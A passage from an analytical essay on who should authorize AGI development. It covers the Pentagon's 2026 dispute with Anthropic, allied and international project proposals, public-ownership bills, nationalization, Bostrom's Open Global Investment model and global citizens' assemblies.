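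Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act in connection with the ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). This 1950 law lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, but it is unclear whether the president can also use it to make a company remove restrictions from its product.

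Anthropic refused on February 26, arguing that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The government then shut Anthropic out instead of compelling it to supply Claude. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), and in March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk. Within about a week, officials had gone from treating Claude as essential to treating it as too dangerous to keep using.

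Hegseth made the designations under two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation because the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's justification, "The record is slim." She also blocked Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's products and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

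On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. The majority also held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

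The Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, but by early October it had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved to other models (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). He expected it to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

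Aschenbrenner could cite this dispute in his favour. An unelected chief executive was setting limits on what an elected government's armed forces could do, and when the government overreached, a judge ruled against it, which is roughly how the constitution is supposed to work. But Anthropic was only declining to sell on certain terms, not commanding the armed forces, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. The refusal would have been much closer to a veto if Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model.

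One of the disputed uses was also the surveillance of Americans, who are supposed to hold the government to account. A contract that permits every lawful use protects them only as well as existing law does. If the government had owned the only frontier lab, no supplier could have refused, and the public might never have heard about the issue. Private labs' independence is a check on the government, but an unreliable one, because it depends on how much a few executives are willing to lose. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

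During the dispute in March 2026, Altman said that he would rather elected governments had more power than private companies, and that AGI might be better as a government project. This is quite a concession from someone building it privately. But by November he and Brockman were defending competition as a protection against concentrated power, and a single government project would end that competition. The two positions are compatible if he thinks a government project would be right in principle but dangerous in practice, or under some presidents. Aschenbrenner insists that the country needs the Project "regardless of the Administration". He may be right, but whether anyone could trust the Project would depend heavily on which administration ran it.

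### The other 96%

The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for the Project couldn't authorize a risk to everybody else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself far enough. American voters would then, in effect, also have chosen a government for foreigners who had no vote.

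Aschenbrenner would include other countries. Close democratic allies would join the Project under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their nuclear work and agreed not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Countries in a wider group, including non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States and its partners wouldn't use superintelligence offensively against them. He also wants the United States to enforce non-proliferation if necessary. Countries in this wider group might benefit from the deal, but they would have no vote on the Project and would be accepting the offer under threat.

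Some states might respond to a rival's AGI project with force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that China would try to stop an American Manhattan Project for AI before it succeeded. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have reason to fear for its survival, and could sabotage the rival's training runs with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might respond by merging its own AI projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan.

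Private projects carry these dangers too. Beijing would have much the same reason to fear a superintelligence built by OpenAI, especially if it assumed that Washington would take the system over. Still, a declared national project would remove any doubt that the system served Washington, and would probably make an early attack more likely. Aschenbrenner answers that a large enough American lead would give the country time to be careful. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a lead can provide time, but aren't convinced that centralizing development would increase the lead.

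### Sharing the decision with allies

In a paper that appeared online in July 2025, Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies. He ranks it against private and national projects on seven criteria, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Criterion | What Belfield means by it | Companies | National government | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
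| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair or right, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders can't steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the system until rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Developers don't race in ways that lead them to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | The project doesn't risk provoking instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
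| Not prone to misuse | Those in control are unlikely to abuse the system, for example to undermine democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project has a realistic chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied partnership comes first on five of the seven criteria. A national government comes first only on security, and companies only on feasibility, because their projects already exist. Adding up the ranks, where lower is better, gives 10 for the partnership and 16 each for companies and a national government. This sum is crude, since ranks don't show how large the differences are and the criteria may not matter equally. The ranks are also the judgements of one researcher, Belfield, who says that the field has no consensus. Still, the tie reflects a trade-off, because on his ranking moving from private labs to a national project improves legitimacy, security and safety but makes conflict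 and abuse of power more likely.

Belfield's standard of legitimacy is easier to meet than a requirement for a mandate, because it depends partly on acceptance and on who benefits. He adds, though, that changes as profound as those from advanced AI may require democratic consent. The partnership would be more inclusive, but only to a limited extent. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, or 14% of the world's population. India, Africa and Latin America would have no part in the decision. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

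The closest precedent Belfield finds is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and allies that share the costs. The program is also notorious for delays and overspending. The United States would have some reason to share control of an AGI project, because the machines and factories that produce advanced chips are largely in allied countries, especially the Netherlands and Taiwan. If excluded, these allies could in theory withhold chips and start their own project. Belfield doubts they would, since the East Asian allies depend on American protection.

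Forethought has continued this work in a series that compares private companies, single governments, coalitions and a project led by the United Nations. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that an international project is feasible and desirable. It includes a draft treaty but warns that the details are almost certainly wrong. The series also considers Intelsat as a model, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Intelsat gave many countries access to satellite communications, but members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with a majority. An AGI consortium with the same voting rule would give allies a share of the technology but leave final decisions to the United States.

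## Would public ownership or a citizens' assembly supply the missing mandate?

Intelsat's members received votes in proportion to their investment, but an investor can own part of a company without having any control over it. "Nationalization" can mean taking ownership of a lab, control over what it trains and releases, or a share of its profits, and a government can take one without the others. It could collect half of a lab's profits and have no say over the next training run, or require a license for every training run without owning any shares. Control matters most for who decides on AGI, but much of the American debate in 2026 has been about profits.

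### Senator Sanders's 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most ambitious bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. According to its official summary, AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. A public fund would hold the shares, worth an estimated $7 trillion, and pay out 5% of their value each year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

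The shares would carry votes, which a seven-person commission, including one AI safety expert, would use to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board. The bill's summary doesn't mention board seats, but this may matter little because shareholders elect the directors.

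Suppose a lab has 1,000 shares with one vote each, and the fund receives 500. If mergers and changes to the company's charter need more than half of all the votes, the commission can block them, and it needs only one more vote to pass them. But shareholders don't normally vote on training runs. To stop one, the commission would have to get its own candidates onto the board and require board approval for large runs. It could then block a run by tying the vote if half the directors sided with it.

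If the fund's 500 shares carry no votes, they bring in as much money as voting shares would, but the public can decide only how to spend it. The lab could start training a superintelligence even if the fund, its largest owner, objected.

Even with voting shares, the fund might lose its power over time. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Companies that lose money rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would drop below half in the first year and to about 30% after ten.

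Sanders said in announcing his bill that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill would give them that ability, but it would also give them a financial reason not to use it, since slowing the labs could shrink everybody's annual payment. A lab with no sales would also escape the tax, however dangerous its research.

Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?* that Altman met Sanders in June and supported a public stake in principle, but not the 50% figure. Sanders's spokesman said Altman hadn't committed to a stake large enough to give the public decision-making power. Altman had already been pitching government ownership to the Trump administration, according to Lichtenberg, and in April he had proposed a public wealth fund.

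Trump liked the idea too, and spoke of a "partnership with the American public". He didn't say whether the public's shares would carry voting rights. His administration's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel is a discouraging precedent, because the government accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would make Americans richer if AGI succeeded, but it would give them almost no say in whether to build it.

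Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If a later Congress passed it, the commission would have a better claim to authorization than any lab's board, and the politicians who appointed it would be accountable to voters. But it would represent only Americans and depend on the labs' staff for most of its technical knowledge.

### Taking over the labs completely

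In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose transferring ownership, control and profits together to the government. They argue that investors might abandon companies whose products millions of people find useful, because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. If that happens, they say, the government should turn the research teams into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

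This plan makes public control depend on a fall in share prices, which looks unlikely given the valuation Anthropic hopes for, and a profitable lab is at least as dangerous as a bankrupt one. Civil service pay could also drive the best researchers to the remaining private labs, leaving the government with the buildings and outdated models. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave.

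Unlike most advocates of a public stake, they address whether to build AGI. They want public labs to make AI useful to society and dismiss replacing humans with AGI as a "fanciful and anti-social goal". But if AGI turns out to be feasible, those labs would be well placed to build it, and a later Congress could tell them to.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the AI labs without waiting for a market downturn. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands and control of it as "a sovereignty question". He would give the owners nothing, and says the government could use the Defense Production Act to seize the labs.

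The argument from sovereignty is strong, since nobody thinks a state should have to buy back its authority over weapons of mass destruction. But the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Ackerman also objects to the industry's growing ties to the security state, which makes the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, an awkward remedy. Even if the public is entitled to take the decision away from the labs, a president who seized them wouldn't automatically have a mandate to build AGI.

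### Control without ownership in Washington and Beijing

Under soft nationalization, a state increases its control over private labs without owning them, using contracts, licensing, export controls and similar powers. In the mildest form, it gathers information, for example by requiring reports on large training runs or stationing inspectors inside a lab, as the US does at nuclear plants. It can go further and demand a veto over customers, releases or training runs, or even the right to choose a lab's directors. A government that took all these powers would control the lab almost as completely as an owner, but the shareholders would keep the profits.

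The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that Washington will tighten its control in stages. Officials would first make sure they could see what the labs were doing, then attach conditions to training and release, and then draw the labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. They would probably seize the labs outright only if these measures failed or a crisis struck, because seizure would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property. The June 2026 interventions fit the early stages fairly well.

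Beijing has more ways to control AI companies than Washington does. It can review their cybersecurity, allocate computing power, direct purchases by state-owned companies, give instructions through Communist Party channels and require companies to register their models. An American lab can challenge an order in court, as Anthropic did, and sometimes win, but a Chinese lab is much less likely to succeed in defying the state.

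Beijing has less reason to seize a lab because it has so much leverage. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering" and points out that a takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made the lab worth controlling. Too much steering could also drive them away, but more slowly. In Washington, the greater danger is that officials leave the labs alone until an emergency and then improvise.

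Soft nationalization does better on accountability than on authorization. It lets someone outside the lab stop the work, at least in principle. But American officials have been relying on laws that Congress passed for other purposes, and Chinese officials don't face competitive elections. Foreigners have no vote in either system. They can switch to another country's models, but that wouldn't protect them from a superintelligence that either country built.

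### Letting the world buy shares

In the Open Global Investment model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2025, private companies build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government still regulates and taxes the companies. A major step would therefore need the support of both the company and the government, whereas in a state-run project it would need only the government's.

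Bostrom's model has practical advantages. It relies on existing company law, doesn't require governments to spend trillions, and gives the labs' current owners little reason to resist. A Kenyan or Brazilian could own part of the company that built AGI, which is more than the Project would offer them.

The main objection is that richer people could buy more votes. About 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, live on less than $3 a day. If they all invested a week's income, they would raise at most about $17 billion and own less than 1% of a $2 trillion company. They would have even less influence if the founders kept shares with extra votes. Regulation and taxes could correct some of this, but mainly for the citizens of the host country. Buying a share is also an odd way to give consent, since people who think nobody should build AGI would have to fund a lab to vote against it.

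| Proposal | Who owns the lab | Who controls training and release | Who gets the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half a US public fund, half private investors | The company, with a possible public veto through the board | Half the public, half private investors |
| A stake like the one in Intel | Mostly private investors | The company | Mostly private investors |
| National labs after a market collapse | The US government | Public managers, overseen by Congress | The public, if there are any |
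| Seizure without compensation | The US government | At first, probably the president | The government |
| Soft nationalization | Private investors | The company and the state, in varying proportions | Private investors |
| Open Global Investment | Investors worldwide | The company's directors, within limits set by the host government | Investors, in proportion to their shares |

### Inefficiency and state power

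Some opponents of public ownership think the government would run AI companies badly. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that Sanders's commission would bring the same agenda into every boardroom and weaken competition. US antitrust law forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies for much the same reason. The bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the government's representatives all had the same goals.

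This objection would be serious for most products, but slowing every AGI lab at once may be the best thing a common owner could do, because no lab would fall behind its rivals by being careful. The bill's rule might hinder this, since voting for the same pause at five rival labs looks a lot like coordination. Schneier and Sanders add that public laboratories have a good record in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power, and that competing labs waste resources by duplicating each other's training runs. Inefficiency could still be dangerous if it took the form of careless safety work.

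Others fear that public ownership would make the state too powerful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. This fear has some basis. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies.

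Sanders's bill tries to answer this objection by making the commission independent and allowing no more than four of its seven members to come from one party. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission similar protections, but in March 2025 Trump fired both of its Democratic members. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now also belongs to Trump's "Super Intelligence Force". Austin points out that this puts him in charge of relations with companies his agency is investigating.

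A better reply is that a state doesn't need to own the labs to control them. A safety regulator that received none of the profits and had no use for the models would have less reason to favour building AGI than a government that owned half of every lab. If the public's shares carried no votes, Sacks's objection would lose most of its force, but the claim that the public was in charge would be just as weakened.

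### A global assembly chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly could give people a say without public ownership. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They want it to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments.

Their case rests on the "stag hunt", a game theory situation named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and settles for a hare only out of fear that somebody else will leave first. Landemore and Tang think the labs are in this position, as are the United States and China. All would prefer a shared slowdown, but none trusts the others to keep to it.

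Suppose a lab assigns a value of 4 to a shared slowdown, 3 to racing whatever its rival does, and 0 to slowing down while its rival races. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. The players therefore need reassurance more than they need a world government to coerce them. Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors who are hired by the labs and judge them by the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

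The reasoning fails if racing alone is worth more to a lab than a shared slowdown, which is worth 4. If racing alone were worth 5, the lab would do better by racing whatever its rival did, so trusting the rival to slow down would not change its choice. The heads of several labs said in September that they wanted a slower pace, which suggests that they value a shared slowdown more than racing. It is less clear that governments do. An official who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of months could decide a war might well value racing alone at far more than 5.

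*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for choosing members by lot. Tang describes how this worked on a smaller scale in Taiwan in 2024, when the government wanted advice on fraudulent online advertisements that used deepfakes. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, then chose 447 people who were statistically representative of the population. They talked in groups of ten, and an idea could go forward only if a member persuaded the other nine. According to Tang, 85% of the assembly agreed to the final package and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature then supported it, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

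A global assembly of 1,000 people, with seats allocated by population, would have roughly 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. No other proposal is nearly as inclusive. It would be harder to organize than Taiwan's, because an authoritarian government could influence who took part or punish members for what they said. Each person would have only about a one in eight million chance of a seat. Tang acknowledges that most people wouldn't be invited, and wants other ways for them to take part.

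Authorization by lottery is unusual because nobody appoints the members of a citizens' assembly or can vote them out, though everyone has an equal chance of being chosen. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on these temporary "mini-publics" and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Members can learn from experts, so competence may be a smaller problem than it seems, at least for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they couldn't build AGI safely or check a lab's models themselves.

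*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore's proposal from August, would give the assembly only weak powers. AI companies would first consult hundreds of millions of people through the companies' chatbots. People would then deliberate with one another online, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a global one, ideally under the United Nations. The result would be a constitution for AI with about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court can enforce.

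Landemore admits that the declaration gained its influence over decades and that many signatories violate it daily. The chatbot consultation could happen within months, but the labs would be running the process meant to limit them. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison. A model that summarized humanity's opinions might therefore distort them.

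### "Strong public buy-in" and the power to refuse

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition goes beyond the first's test of competence and requires something like authorization. Most of the other proposals let development continue unless somebody stops it. The statement reverses this default, much as Lazar and Pascal's democratic "greenlight" would.

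But the statement didn't define strong public buy-in, so it is unclear whether the ban should end if 60% of the world's people approved and 70% of Europeans objected. The ban also covers only superintelligence, so a lab could build AGI without breaking it, even if that AGI could then design something more powerful. Like the assembly's constitution, the statement binds nobody. When world leaders called for a slower race at the United Nations in September 2026, the institute's Anthony Aguirre welcomed their words but asked for "practical solutions" (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

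A national legislature could bind a lab that refused to cooperate. It could ban training runs above a certain size until an assembly had approved them, and punish a company that went ahead. An assembly can have real effects when other institutions act on its recommendations. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion, parliament called a referendum, and voters changed the constitution in 2018. In France, by contrast, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but the government then weakened or dropped many of them.

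A government that refused would be much harder to bind. Landemore suggests that it could lose diplomatic credibility, preferential supplies of chips and its place in joint safety research. These penalties might persuade a middle-sized country. But the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so other countries would struggle to withhold them from Washington. China has been working for years to do without that supply. Excluding either country from safety research could also backfire, because everyone else would still be exposed to whatever it built.
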